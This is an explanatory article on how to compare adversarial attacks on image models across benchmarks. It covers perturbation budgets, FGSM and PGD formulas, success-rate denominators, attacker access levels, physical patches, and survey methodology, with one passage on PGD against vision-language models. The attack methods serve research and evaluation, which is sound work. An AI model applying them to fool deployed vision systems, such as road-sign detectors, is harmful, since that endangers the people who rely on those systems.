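# Comparing adversarial attacks on vision models across benchmarks and threat models

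## What is being compared when two attacks are compared

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. In computer vision the input is usually a photograph, and the alteration is often too faint for a person to notice. In a typical case from the survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), the image classifier VGG-19 recognised a robin with 98.23% confidence, then misclassified the same picture after each pixel was changed by at most 4/255 of the brightness range. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) described such inputs for deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and named them adversarial examples. Researchers have since published hundreds of methods for producing them. Each method is called an attack, and the model it targets is called the victim.

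A paper that introduces an attack usually reports the percentage of images on which the attack worked. Readers tend to compare these percentages across papers, even though the percentages often measure different things.

### The size of a change

Write an image as a list x of pixel values between 0 and 1, its correct label as y, and the change to it as δ. The model f takes the altered image x + δ, and a loss L measures how far its output lies from the correct label. Training pushes the loss down. An attack pushes it up, within limits:

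maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1

The last condition keeps the result a valid image, with no pixel darker than black or brighter than white. The one before it caps the size of the change. The cap ε is the perturbation budget, and ‖δ‖ₚ is a norm, a rule that turns a whole list of pixel changes into one number. Four norms are in common use. ℓ0 counts the pixels that changed, ℓ1 adds up the absolute changes, ℓ2 takes the square root of the sum of their squares (ordinary straight-line distance), and ℓ∞ takes the largest single change. Here are three ways of altering a grey image of four pixels:

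| Change δ | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (0.06, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| B: (0.03, −0.04, 0, 0) | 2 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| C: (0.02, −0.02, 0.02, −0.02) | 4 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

A is the smallest change and C the largest under ℓ0 and ℓ1, but the order reverses under ℓ2 and ℓ∞. A value of ε is therefore meaningful only when the norm is given, and an attack that concentrates its changes will look small under one norm and large under another.

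The scale used to measure distortion matters too. A budget of 8/255 on pixel values from 0 to 1 is the same as a budget of 8 on values from 0 to 255, and both conventions are in use. Some authors also average over pixels. Szegedy and colleagues reported a root-mean-square distortion of 0.058 for one network on 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, which is equivalent to an ℓ2 norm of about 1.6.

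Averaging the size of a perturbation over pixel values can reverse a trend. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, trained separate classifiers on the same photographs of vegetable seeds at several resolutions, and measured the mean squared change per pixel value that was enough to fool each classifier on 90% of images. For one undefended architecture, this threshold fell tenfold, from 1.74 × 10⁻⁶ at 64 × 64 pixels to 1.73 × 10⁻⁷ at 400 × 400, and they conclude that high-resolution images are easier to attack. But the larger image has 39 times as many values to change. Converted to a plain ℓ2 norm, which is an equally correct measure, the same threshold roughly doubles, from 0.15 to 0.29.

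A fixed-budget attack takes ε as given and looks for a δ within it that causes an error. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest δ that causes an error. The original attack of Szegedy and colleagues was a minimum-norm attack. It searched for the nearest image, by ℓ2 distance, to which the network would assign a chosen wrong label. Because the exact minimum is impractical to compute for a neural network, they minimised a weighted sum of the size of δ and the loss, and searched over the weight.

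Authors usually report a success rate at one ε for fixed-budget attacks, and the mean or median size of the change for minimum-norm attacks. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) point out in *AttackBench*, a benchmark of gradient-based attacks, that these two kinds of figure are not directly comparable. Suppose one attack succeeds on 70% of images at 8/255 and another has a median size of 5/255. The median guarantees only that the second attack succeeds on at least half of the images at 8/255, so its success rate there could be higher or lower than 70%.

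### Gradient sign attacks

Most of the attacks in later sections descend from one formula, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced as the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

The gradient ∇ₓL has one number per pixel, which gives how steeply the loss rises, or falls if the number is negative, as that pixel gets brighter. FGSM uses only the sign of each number and moves every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. An ℓ∞ limit applies only to the largest change, so there is no reason to move any pixel by less. If the gradient on the four-pixel image is (0.5, −2, 0.1, −0.3) and ε is 0.02, the attack produces change C from the table, and the predicted rise in the loss is 0.02 × (0.5 + 2 + 0.1 + 0.3) = 0.058.

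Goodfellow and colleagues observed that when a linear model has n inputs and an average weight of size m, changing each input by at most ε can move the output by εmn. With ε fixed, the effect grows with the number of pixels, so it is small for four pixels and much larger for thousands. They took this as the reason imperceptible changes can do so much harm in large images.

For a linear model the single step is the best possible one. Real networks bend, and the gradient at the starting point can mislead. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore took many small steps of size α, recomputed the gradient after each, and clipped every pixel back to within ε of its original value:

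x₀ = x, xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ)))

They moved each pixel by one brightness level out of 255 per step, and took ten steps for a budget of 8. They called this the basic iterative method, which other papers call I-FGSM. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) identified it as a case of projected gradient descent (PGD) and ran it from random starting points inside the permitted region. When they used 100,000 starting points around a single image, the final loss values clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find a much higher loss. Another variant, MI-FGSM, adds momentum by making each step follow a decaying sum of past gradients, so that one unusual gradient has less effect on the direction of the search.

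### Counting successes

None of these methods is sure to work on a given image. Kurakin and colleagues called every image their attacks produced an "adversarial image", whether or not the classifier got it wrong, and measured how often the classifier did get them wrong. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test images on which the attack succeeds. Its counterpart is robust accuracy, the share that the model still classifies correctly under attack at a given ε.

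An attack's success rate can be measured over all test images or only over those the model classified correctly before the attack. Suppose a model misclassifies 20 of 100 clean images, and an attack makes it misclassify 40 of the other 80. Over all images, 60 of 100 are now wrong, so the success rate is 60%. Over the initially correct images, it is 40 out of 80, or 50%. Robust accuracy is 40% either way. An attack that left every image unchanged would have a success rate of 20% if all errors counted, and zero if only initially correct images did.

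Papers use the same name for both counts. Cinà and colleagues divide by all images and treat an image the model already gets wrong as a success with a perturbation of size zero, so robust accuracy at ε = 0 equals ordinary clean accuracy. The formula in Guo and colleagues also divides by all adversarial examples. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues count only images the model initially classifies correctly, as does *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021), a survey of attacks that work without the victim's weights. *SAIPAS* (2025), on attacks against radar target recognition, uses this second count but calls it "fooling rate", and cites earlier papers that call it "attack success rate" and "error rate".

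Converting between the two requires the victim's clean accuracy, so readers can't do it when a paper reports only a success rate. If c is clean accuracy and s is the success rate on initially correct images, robust accuracy is c(1 − s). The success rate over all images is 1 − c(1 − s), provided that the attack leaves the initial errors wrong. In the example, robust accuracy is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the success rate over all images is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

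The choice of denominator cannot change which of two attacks does better on the same victim and the same images, but it can change the result of a comparison across victims. Suppose model P has 60% clean accuracy and loses 40% of its correct answers to an attack, while model Q has 95% clean accuracy and loses 50% of its correct answers. Counting only initially correct images, the attack does better against Q, at 50% to 40%. Counting all images, it does better against P, at 64% to 52.5%, because this count includes the mistakes P made without the attack.

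Counting only initially correct images has a drawback too, because the set of images then depends on the victim. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) uses the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, and keeps 8,706, 8,174 and 9,006 of them for three defended models. The three success rates are therefore measured on overlapping but different sets of images. An easy remedy is to publish clean accuracy alongside the success rates, or to add a comparison on the images that all the models get right.

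Papers also differ somewhat in what they count as an error. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, note that some papers accept any change in the predicted label, whether or not the original prediction was right. Taken literally, that rule counts an attack as successful even when it changes a wrong label to the correct one. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider the definitions nearly equivalent for accurate models and small image changes, which seems fair, but the difference could be visible for a model that misclassifies 20 of 100 images before any attack.

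### One attack, many success rates

Even when the counting is settled, an attack's success rate depends on the model being attacked. Goodfellow and colleagues used the same formula, FGSM at ε = 0.25, against three models on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A simple linear-type classifier misclassified 99.9% of the attacked images, and a deeper network misclassified 89.4%. A network of the same deeper type, trained on both adversarial and clean examples, misclassified 17.9%.

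Changing the budget can change which attack is stronger against the same model. Kurakin and colleagues ran a one-step attack and an iterated attack on all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, with budgets from 2 to 128 brightness levels. The iterated attack was stronger below about 48 and then stopped improving. Accuracy under the one-step attack kept falling, almost to zero at 128, though by then people could not recognise the pictures either. Mahmood and Rathbun give an example of a comparison that ignores the budget. Against the classifier Inception v3, the published success rate is 92.2% for the Square attack and 100% for ZO-ADMM, but Square had to stay within an ℓ2 distance of 5 for a success to count, while ZO-ADMM had no such limit.

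The attacker's access to the model matters as much. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) used ResNet-50 to build adversarial examples from 1,000 images at ε = 16/255. On ResNet-50 itself, where the attacks could use the gradients, I-FGSM had a success rate of 99.6% and one-step FGSM 49.2%. They then tested the same examples on VGG-16, which was not used to make them, and I-FGSM dropped to 36.5% while FGSM reached 54.6%. Which of the two attacks is stronger therefore depends on whether the attacker has the target model's weights.

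A success rate therefore describes a combination of attack, victim model, images, budget and attacker access. If two published figures differ in more than one of these, readers cannot attribute the gap between them to the attack.

### Three questions behind the same numbers

People read tables of success rates and robust accuracies for different reasons, and the test that serves one reason can be useless for another.

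Someone who wants to know which attack is strongest should hold the victim, images, budget and access fixed and vary the attack.

Someone who wants to know which model is most robust should fix the budget and the access, vary the model, and run the strongest available attacks on each one. Mądry and colleagues put the two tasks into a single expression, in which the attacker maximises the loss over permitted changes and the trainer chooses weights that make this maximum small. Usually nobody can compute the true maximum. A successful attack proves that an error exists within ε, but a failed one proves very little, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the real figure. For example, the specially trained network with the 17.9% error rate above had a 19.6% error rate when Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on examples built from the original, undefended network. The direct test, which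 used the trained network's own gradients, had therefore not found the worst case.

Model leaderboards deal with this by testing every model with the same strong attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects 186 defended models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests each model with AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy. AutoAttack's success rate against it is therefore 24.7% over all images, or 19.6% over the images the model initially classified correctly. Such a table ranks models, but it cannot show how AutoAttack compares with other attacks because it includes no others.

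Benchmark numbers are least useful for judging how much danger a deployed system faces. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues kept 46% accuracy against an attacker with full access and 64% against attackers without it, so the relevant figure depends on who can get the weights. The danger also depends on which errors matter. Kurakin and colleagues note that a successful attack on ImageNet can be as uninteresting as making the model mistake one breed of sled dog for another. An attacker in the street may also have no way to edit pixels, although when Kurakin and colleagues printed altered images and photographed them with a phone under ordinary indoor light, the classifier still got a large fraction wrong. But a sticker on a road sign is not bound by an ℓ∞ limit, and Carlini and colleagues doubt that real adversaries have much financial reason to attack self-driving cars.

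They argue that budgets stated as norms are worth using even though they match real threats poorly. In their view, robustness within a small ε does not carry over to realistic attackers, but failure within it almost certainly does. A high attack success rate at a small budget is therefore a good reason to distrust a model, while a low rate is a much weaker reason to trust it.

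## Classifying an attack by access, realisation, goal and task

The first step in comparing two attacks is to record the conditions under which each success rate was measured. Authors usually shorten these to a word or two, such as "black-box" or "physical", but such labels omit most of the relevant details, and researchers define them differently. A full record lists separately the attacker's goal, what the attacker can learn about the victim model, what the attacker may change, whether the change is made in an image file or in front of a camera, and the victim model's task.

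### Goal, knowledge and capability

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) reviewed a decade of research on attacks against machine learning and described each attacker by goal, knowledge and capability.

The first part of an attacker's goal is the kind of harm. An integrity violation gets a wrong output from a system that otherwise works normally. An availability violation stops legitimate users from using it, and a privacy violation extracts information about the system, its data or its users. Adversarial examples are mostly used for integrity violations. Biggio and Roli then separate two choices that are easy to confuse. The attacker may want errors on particular inputs or on any input, and may want one particular wrong label or any wrong label.

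Researchers use "targeted" to describe both which inputs an attack affects and which labels it must produce. Biggio and Roli use it for particular inputs, and warn in a footnote that another paper uses it for particular labels, which is the common usage in vision. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of attacks that work without access to the victim model's internals, defines a targeted attack as one that must produce a chosen label and an untargeted attack as one that may produce any wrong label. If a man wants a face recognition system to identify him as anybody but himself, Biggio and Roli would call the attack targeted because it concerns one person's photographs, while Suya and colleagues would call it untargeted. On a model with 1,000 classes, an untargeted attack in this second sense can succeed with any of 999 labels and a targeted attack with only one, so a record should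 state which labels count as success.

An attacker's knowledge has four components, which Biggio and Roli write as θ = (D, X, f, w): the training data, the features the model takes as input, the learning algorithm and the trained weights. A hat marks a component that the attacker has to approximate. Perfect knowledge is (D, X, f, w). If the attacker knows the algorithm but has to collect similar data and train a copy, it is (D̂, X, f, ŵ). If the attacker also has to guess the algorithm, it is (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ).

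Even an attacker with "zero knowledge" has (D̂, X̂, f̂, ŵ), where the hats indicate partial knowledge of each component. Biggio and Roli point out that anyone attacking an image classifier knows its inputs are pixels, and anyone attacking an animal classifier knows it was trained on pictures of animals.

Capability covers whether the attacker can alter the training data or only the inputs to a finished model, and what limits apply to those changes. Malware, for instance, has to keep working after the attacker has disguised it. For images, the usual limit is the perturbation budget.

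*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes as AI 100-2, extends this scheme. It gives the stage of learning its own heading, treats generative models separately from predictive ones, and splits the attacker's capability into six items: training data control, model control, test data control, source code control, limits on changing labels, and query access. It also gives each class of attack a code. Evasion, which means fooling a trained model with altered inputs, is NISTAML.022, and black-box evasion is NISTAML.025.

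Two of these additions help with comparing attacks on vision models. The taxonomy now treats query access separately from knowledge. An attacker can have a model's weights but no way to query the deployed copy, or can query it without knowing anything about its internals. The taxonomy also counts knowledge of the defence as part of white-box knowledge, so it covers adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence.

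The codes are too coarse to serve as a record, since nearly every test-time attack on a vision model falls under one of the two. In June 2025 NIST posted a notice of an error on page x of the document by Vassilev and colleagues, where the index of codes starts, so it is worth checking for a correction before copying the codes.

Universality is part of an attack's goal, although Vassilev and colleagues discuss universal perturbations under the white-box heading. Most attacks compute a new δ for each image, whereas a universal perturbation is a single δ that causes errors on most images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found one by optimising it over one sample image after another. The attacker computes it once and can then reuse it on images that were not available beforehand. Finding a δ for one image is easier but must be repeated for every image, so neither the success rates nor the amounts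 of computation are directly comparable between the two kinds of attack.

### Five levels of access

Suppose a classifier, given a photograph of a cat, assigns a score of 0.62 to "cat", 0.21 to "fox", 0.09 to "dog", and less to every other class. Attackers differ in how much of this output they see.

**Gradients.** An attacker with the weights can compute how each pixel affects each score. FGSM and PGD need this level of access.

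An attacker with **full scores** sees the score for every class but can find the slope only by experiment. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes a widely used loss that falls as the model's confidence in the original top class drops relative to the highest-scoring other class. In its simplest form, the loss is the gap between the two scores, here 0.62 − 0.21 = 0.41, and the attack succeeds once the gap drops below zero. If a step of length h in some direction changes the gap from 0.41 to 0.40, the slope in that direction is about −0.01/h. Repeating this in many directions gives an estimate of the gradient. Other attacks skip the estimate and try random changes, keeping those that shrink the gap.

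**Top-k scores.** With k = 2, the attacker sees 0.62 for the cat and 0.21 for the fox, and can still compute the gap between them. With k = 1, the attacker no longer sees the fox's score. In either case, an attacker who wants the label "dog" sees no score for it, and so cannot tell whether a change has helped. Suya and colleagues think top-k access is the most likely setting for attacks on commercial services. Clarifai's models, for example, return scores for at most 200 classes.

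In a **label-only** attack, the attacker sees only the predicted label, such as "cat". Small changes to the original image leave the label unchanged, so the attacker can't estimate a gradient there. Most of these attacks therefore start from a reference image that already gets the output the attacker wants, and move it towards the original while keeping the label wrong. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes one such attack, HopSkipJump, which repeatedly moves the image along an estimated gradient and projects it back to the boundary where the label changes.

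In the **no-query** setting, the attacker gets no output from the victim model and has to rely on a transfer attack. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) defines this setting as full access to one or more surrogate models and zero queries to the victim while building the adversarial examples.

The word "black-box" can cover every access level except the first, and the differences between them are large. With a limit of 10,000 queries, Suya and colleagues report 20% success for the best label-only attack and near-perfect success for attacks with access to full scores. The access level also affects what researchers measure. Label-only attacks tend to be minimum-norm attacks, while many score-based attacks work within a fixed perturbation budget. Liu and colleagues made the two types comparable by running Bandits, a score-based attack, at different budgets and searching for the smallest ε at which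 it worked.

A record should also state how the feedback arrives. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) criticises the assumption that attackers can always get an explicit answer from the model. A hospital that uses machine learning to spot suspicious access to patient records has no reason to offer a public interface. The attacker may have to infer the output from a later event, as when malware stops reporting back because the system has caught it. An attack that needs thousands of answers might be quick against a public interface and impractical without one, although the feedback is "label only" in both cases.

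### Data and surrogates as a form of access

Two attackers who get the same answers from the victim can still differ in what they bring with them. Suya and colleagues examined 164 attacks published up to 2023 and sorted them along four axes:

1. **Query access:** whether the attacker can query the victim before submitting the final image.
2. **Feedback:** whether a query returns a label, top-k scores or all scores.
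3. **Quality of auxiliary data:** whether the attacker's own data has no overlap, partial overlap or complete overlap with the victim's training data. Overlap refers to the kinds of images and labels, so a fresh sample from the same source counts as complete overlap.
4. **Quantity of auxiliary data:** whether the attacker starts with enough data to train a useful model.

Feedback only matters to an attacker who can send queries, so the first two axes make four columns. The other two make six rows. In the resulting table of 24 cells, Suya and colleagues found no published attack for twelve:

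| Overlap with the victim's data | Enough data to train a model? | No queries | Label only | Top-k scores | Full scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | attacks exist | attacks exist | one attack | attacks exist |
| None | Yes | empty | empty | empty | empty |
| Partial | No | attacks exist | empty | empty | attacks exist |
| Partial | Yes | empty | empty | empty | empty |
| Complete | No | attacks exist | attacks exist | empty | attacks exist |
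| Complete | Yes | attacks exist | attacks exist | empty | attacks exist |

Eight of the twelve gaps are in the two rows where the attacker has plenty of data that differs from the victim's. Suya and colleagues consider this perhaps the most realistic situation, because anyone can collect many roughly similar pictures from the internet, but few people can sample from a company's private training data.

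Attacks that use no data sit in the table's top row by convention, since overlap does not apply to them. Pretrained surrogates, which are published models trained by somebody else, form a sub-axis. When an attacker downloads a surrogate and has no training images, Suya and colleagues record the quantity of data as zero and base its quality on the surrogate's training data. An attacker with a downloaded ImageNet model and an ImageNet-trained victim therefore falls in the row for complete overlap and too little data, as does much of the literature on transfer attacks. The row's name is rather misleading, because the attacker benefits from all of ImageNet through the surrogate's weights. A record should therefore name the surrogate and its training data.

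The line between enough data and too little is also vague. Suya and colleagues suggest drawing it where a surrogate comes within some percentage of the victim's accuracy, but they do not specify the percentage.

### Attacks in the empty cells

At least two of the empty cells now appear to have occupants.

Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, argue that transfer attacks usually rely on knowledge the attacker should not have. In nearly all of the 18 published methods they list, the surrogate and the victim shared both training data and labels. For their own test, they collected about two million images from services such as Flickr and Google. They trained surrogates on subsets of 2, 14 or 25 classes, with roughly 1,000 training images per class, and attacked ImageNet models without querying them. With two-class surrogates,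 the victims' accuracy fell by an average of 10.66% to 20.51%, depending on the method used to generate the perturbations.

This attack seems to belong in the cell for partial overlap, enough data and no queries. Partial seems the better choice because Jalwana and colleagues' surrogates distinguished far fewer classes than the victim models did. The overlap could also be called complete, because they searched for images using ImageNet's own class names.

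Liu and colleagues combined queries with unrelated data. They ran auxiliary images through a reference model, collected the gradients, and trained a network to compress them into a small set of useful directions. They then searched only those directions when attacking the victim model. In one case they used photographs of faces to attack a classifier of bird species. With label-only feedback, this attack would fill the cell for no overlap and enough data. If their smallest auxiliary sets, of about 1,000 images, are too small to count as enough, the attack moves up one row, but it still represents a new kind of attacker because the earlier label-only attacks in that cell used no data.

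A claim of "no overlap" also needs checking here, because developers often train a bird classifier on ImageNet before adapting it to birds. A reference model trained on everyday photographs may therefore have more in common with the victim than the labels suggest. Liu and colleagues tested some victims trained from scratch for comparison.

*Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) describes a label-only attack that uses one or more surrogate models to improve its gradient estimate. Suya and colleagues had found pretrained surrogates in attacks that make no queries and in attacks that see full scores, but not in label-only attacks.

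None of these three papers uses top-k scores, and five of the six cells in that column were empty. *GSBAᴷ* (2025) belongs under full scores, because the victim returns the probabilities of all classes. The "top-K" in its title describes the goal, which is to push the correct label out of the model's K highest predictions or to replace all K with chosen ones. Suya and colleagues tried to improve on NES, the one attack in the top-k column, by adapting a stronger score-based method. Their version beat NES but mostly did worse than an attack that used only labels, so the top-k setting may be technically difficult as well as neglected.

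### What "grey-box" means

Researchers commonly describe an attacker's access as white-box (full knowledge of the victim model), black-box (little or no knowledge) or grey-box (something in between), but they draw the lines between these categories in different places.

Papers disagree most clearly about transfer attacks, which some call black-box and others grey-box. *Gradient Confusion* (a shortened title) divides black-box attacks into transfer-based and query-based ones, and *Defense That Attacks* and Guo and colleagues also class transfer attacks as black-box. *The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a study of attacks on traffic sign recognition, says transfer attacks are "commonly classified as gray-box", a few sentences after describing attacks on surrogates as black-box. Biggio and Roli also use grey-box for an attacker who trains a surrogate on similar data.

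Guo and colleagues use the term grey-box for attacks with partial knowledge, such as knowing the victim's architecture but not its weights, or having access to similar training data. This is hard to reconcile with their treatment of transfer attacks, since a surrogate trained on the victim's own dataset looks like partial knowledge. Jalwana and colleagues take the strictest view, calling an attack purely black-box only if the attacker has no prior knowledge of the victim's training data or classes.

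Papers also disagree about whether access to confidence scores counts as black-box. *BinarySelect to Improve Accessibility of Black-Box Attack Research* (2024), which concerns text classifiers, treats it as black-box but notes that some earlier papers call it grey-box.

Even the definition of "white-box" varies. Guo and colleagues require the attacker to know the model's architecture and weights. Vassilev and colleagues also require knowledge of the training data, and give an attacker who knows the model but not its training data as an example of grey-box. Someone who downloads a public model without its training data and runs PGD on it is therefore a white-box attacker by the first definition and a grey-box attacker by the second, although the gradient is the same with or without that data.

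A search for "black-box attacks" will find some transfer attacks and miss others because papers label them differently. It is safer to record the feedback, number of queries, data and surrogate models separately, and to keep labels such as "black-box" only as a note of each paper's wording.

### What changes, and where

Guo and colleagues distinguish attacks that edit pixels, attacks that work through physical objects, and attacks that alter a model's internal representation of an image. A norm and an ε describe pixel edits well. For a patch, the useful limits are its area and position, because the attacker can usually choose any colours inside it.

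Real attackers may ignore such limits. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages that marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images rather than by optimisation. Cropping an image can change almost every pixel value by a large amount without making it look suspicious, so this entry sometimes needs a description in words instead of a number.

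Ji and colleagues define a digital attack as one that modifies the model's input image directly, and a physical attack as one that alters the surroundings, which a sensor then captures. A physical attack has four steps: compute the pattern, manufacture it, capture it with a camera, and present the captured image to the model. Researchers can carry out some of these steps and simulate the rest, which creates cases that are neither fully digital nor fully physical:

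- pasting a patch into existing photographs
- rendering a patterned object in a simulator
- printing the pattern, photographing it, and giving the photographs to a model later
- placing the object in front of a complete working system

*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on robots and vehicles, shows how much the split between digital and physical attacks can hide. It labels ELA and NS Attack physical, but the only dataset it lists for either is CARLA, a driving simulator. For CAMOU, another attack it labels physical, the dataset entry is Unreal Engine, a video game engine. Yet it labels a patch by Thys and colleagues, which hides people from a detector, digital. The labels may reflect the setting each attack was designed for, but then the patch would seem to be physical too. Filtering the survey's table for physical attacks would return results from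 simulators and leave out a patch that a person could carry down the street.

One remedy is to record the last step that the researchers carried out. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025), a method for assessing the risk of attacks on a given system, keeps separate fields for digital and physical success rates, so that a high success rate on image files cannot be used in place of a missing camera test. A third field for simulation would deal with most of the cases above.

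### What the victim does

The last entry is the victim model's task. An image classifier returns one label, so an untargeted attack either changes it or does not. An object detector returns a set of boxes, each with a label and a score, so it can fail in several ways. Guo and colleagues list missed objects and false detections as separate measures, along with the drop in mean average precision, a standard summary of a detector's accuracy. A segmentation model labels every pixel, so an attack can succeed on part of an image and fail on the rest.

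The same attack method can be used on different tasks. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) ran PGD against LLaVA and Llama 3.2 Vision, two models that answer questions about pictures. The update rule is the same one used on classifiers, but the output is a written answer, and they measured how much accuracy fell on a question-answering test.

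An attack's application does not determine its task. Traffic sign recognition consists of finding the sign in the scene and then classifying it. Ji and colleagues built their printed patches against classifiers and reported a success rate of up to 90%, but this does not show whether the patches would also stop a detector from finding the sign.

### Three attacks written out in full

A paper often needs more than one record. For example, Shapira and colleagues count four records for a paper that describes a white-box and a black-box version of an attack and tests both in two domains. The table below has one record for each of three very different attacks. The first comes from the transfer study by Wang and colleagues, and the second comes from Liu and colleagues. The third is ShapeShifter (2018), which uses a printed pattern on a stop sign.

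| Entry | Gradient attack | Label-only attack | Printed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | I-FGSM | HopSkipJump | ShapeShifter |
| Victim | ResNet-50 | Vision Transformer | object detector |
| Task | classification | classification | detection |
| Error wanted | any wrong label | any wrong label | sign missed or mislabelled |
| Scope | new δ for each image | new δ for each image | one object, many views |
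| Feedback | gradients | label, with queries until the attack nears convergence | gradients |
| Surrogate | none | none | none |
| What may change | all pixels, ℓ∞ up to 16/255 | all pixels, smallest ℓ2 | surface of the sign |
| Realisation | image file | image file | printed object and camera |
| Test material | 1,000 images | 100 correctly classified ImageNet images | real-world recordings |
| Result | 99.6% success | median ℓ2 of 1.63 | depends on viewing conditions |

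The first attack can fairly be called "white-box", but only for this row of results. Testing the same altered images on VGG-16 needs a second record, with VGG-16 as the victim, ResNet-50 as the surrogate and no queries. Since the pixels are identical in both records, "white-box" must describe the attacker's access to a particular victim rather than the adversarial examples themselves.

The term "decision-based" fits the second attack, because the attacker sees only the predicted class, but it doesn't capture the effect of outside data. Liu and colleagues ran HopSkipJump again with directions learned from a reference model and 9,000 other ImageNet images. The attacker still saw only the predicted class, but the median distance fell from 1.63 to 1.07. At an ℓ2 budget of 2, the share of images that the victim still classified correctly fell from 39% to 20%. The two versions belong in different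 rows of the table by Suya and colleagues, because comparing them as equals would attribute to the search method a gain that came partly from extra data.

The record also shows that the 39% is out of 100 images that the victim model had classified correctly before the attack, so it is not robust accuracy over a whole test set.

Li and colleagues code the third attack as "white-box" and "physical". Both labels are reasonable, but "white-box" suggests that the attacker has some connection to the system under attack. The attacker needs the weights only while designing the pattern, and needs no further contact with the detector once the sign is up. An attacker who can get a copy of the model beforehand is a very different threat from one who has to break into a moving car.

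Vassilev and colleagues explain that a detector is harder to attack because the attack has to fool the classification in multiple bounding boxes at different scales and survive changes in distance, angle, lighting and camera. They describe the attack's aim as evading the detector, which could mean that the detector either misses the sign or mislabels it. A car might respond differently to these two errors, so the record should count them separately. The record also has to state what counts as one trial, because a short film of a single sign contains hundreds of frames, and a success rate over frames has a very different denominator from a success rate over signs.

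## Building a structured survey of attacks

A standard record is only useful once somebody has found the attacks and filled one in for each. Reading whatever a search engine ranks highest favours famous papers, and two people who work that way will probably end up with different lists. The authors of a systematic review instead settle their question, search and inclusion rules before they look at results, and publish all of them so that other people can repeat the work. For attacks on vision models, the steps are:

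1. Write down the question.
2. Choose the databases or conferences, the search terms and the dates.
3. Write the inclusion and exclusion rules.
4. Screen titles and abstracts, then the full text of whatever remains.
5. Enter each attack in a coding sheet, and have a second person code the same papers independently.
6. Appraise the quality of each study.
7. Synthesise the results, which need not mean combining numbers.

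### Four surveys and how researchers made them

Published surveys differ a lot in how many of these steps they document. Suya and colleagues searched 13 security, machine-learning and vision conferences with the keywords "transfer", "attack", "black-box" and "query", then followed citations in both directions. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) covers attacks that change a single pixel. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) covers attacks that involve diffusion models, which generate images or text by removing noise step by step. Most of the papers it reviews concern language or vision-language models, but 18 concern attacks on image classifiers. Wang and colleagues collected transfer attacks and reran them under one setting.

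| Survey | Search | Number left after each stage | Final set | New tests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suya and colleagues | 13 conferences, 2014–2023, then citations | not reported | 164 attacks | a few |
| Morshed and colleagues | 3 databases, October 2017 to February 2026 | 3,929 → 282 → 73 → 48 → 32 | 32 studies | no |
| Alotaibi and Ahmed | 6 databases and conference proceedings, to May 2026, then citations | 154 → 94 → 50 | 50 papers | no |
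| Wang and colleagues | not reported | not reported | over 100 attacks | yes |

Wang and colleagues specify their models, images and attack parameters, but not how they found the attacks. This omission has little effect on their ranking of the attacks they tested, because they made the measurements themselves. It would be a serious problem if the results were used to estimate how often a new transfer attack improves on an old one, because readers can't tell whether the hundred or so attacks tested are typical.

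Many surveys have neither a documented search nor new tests. Guo and colleagues call their survey comprehensive without explaining how they looked for papers. Wei, Tang and colleagues (2022) do the same in *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision*, which reviews over 150 papers. Surveys like these are good for learning how attacks work, but their counts are less reliable. Wei and colleagues report 18 physical attacks on classifiers since 2017, but readers can't judge how complete that count is without knowing how they searched.

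### What PRISMA does and does not guarantee

PRISMA, short for Preferred Reporting Items for Systematic reviews and Meta-Analyses, is the usual reporting standard. *The PRISMA 2020 statement* (Page, McKenzie and colleagues, 2021), the current version, lists 27 items to report, including the full search strategy for every database, how many people screened each record, and how many records remained after each stage. Page and colleagues designed it mainly for reviews of health interventions, but many of the items apply to other reviews.

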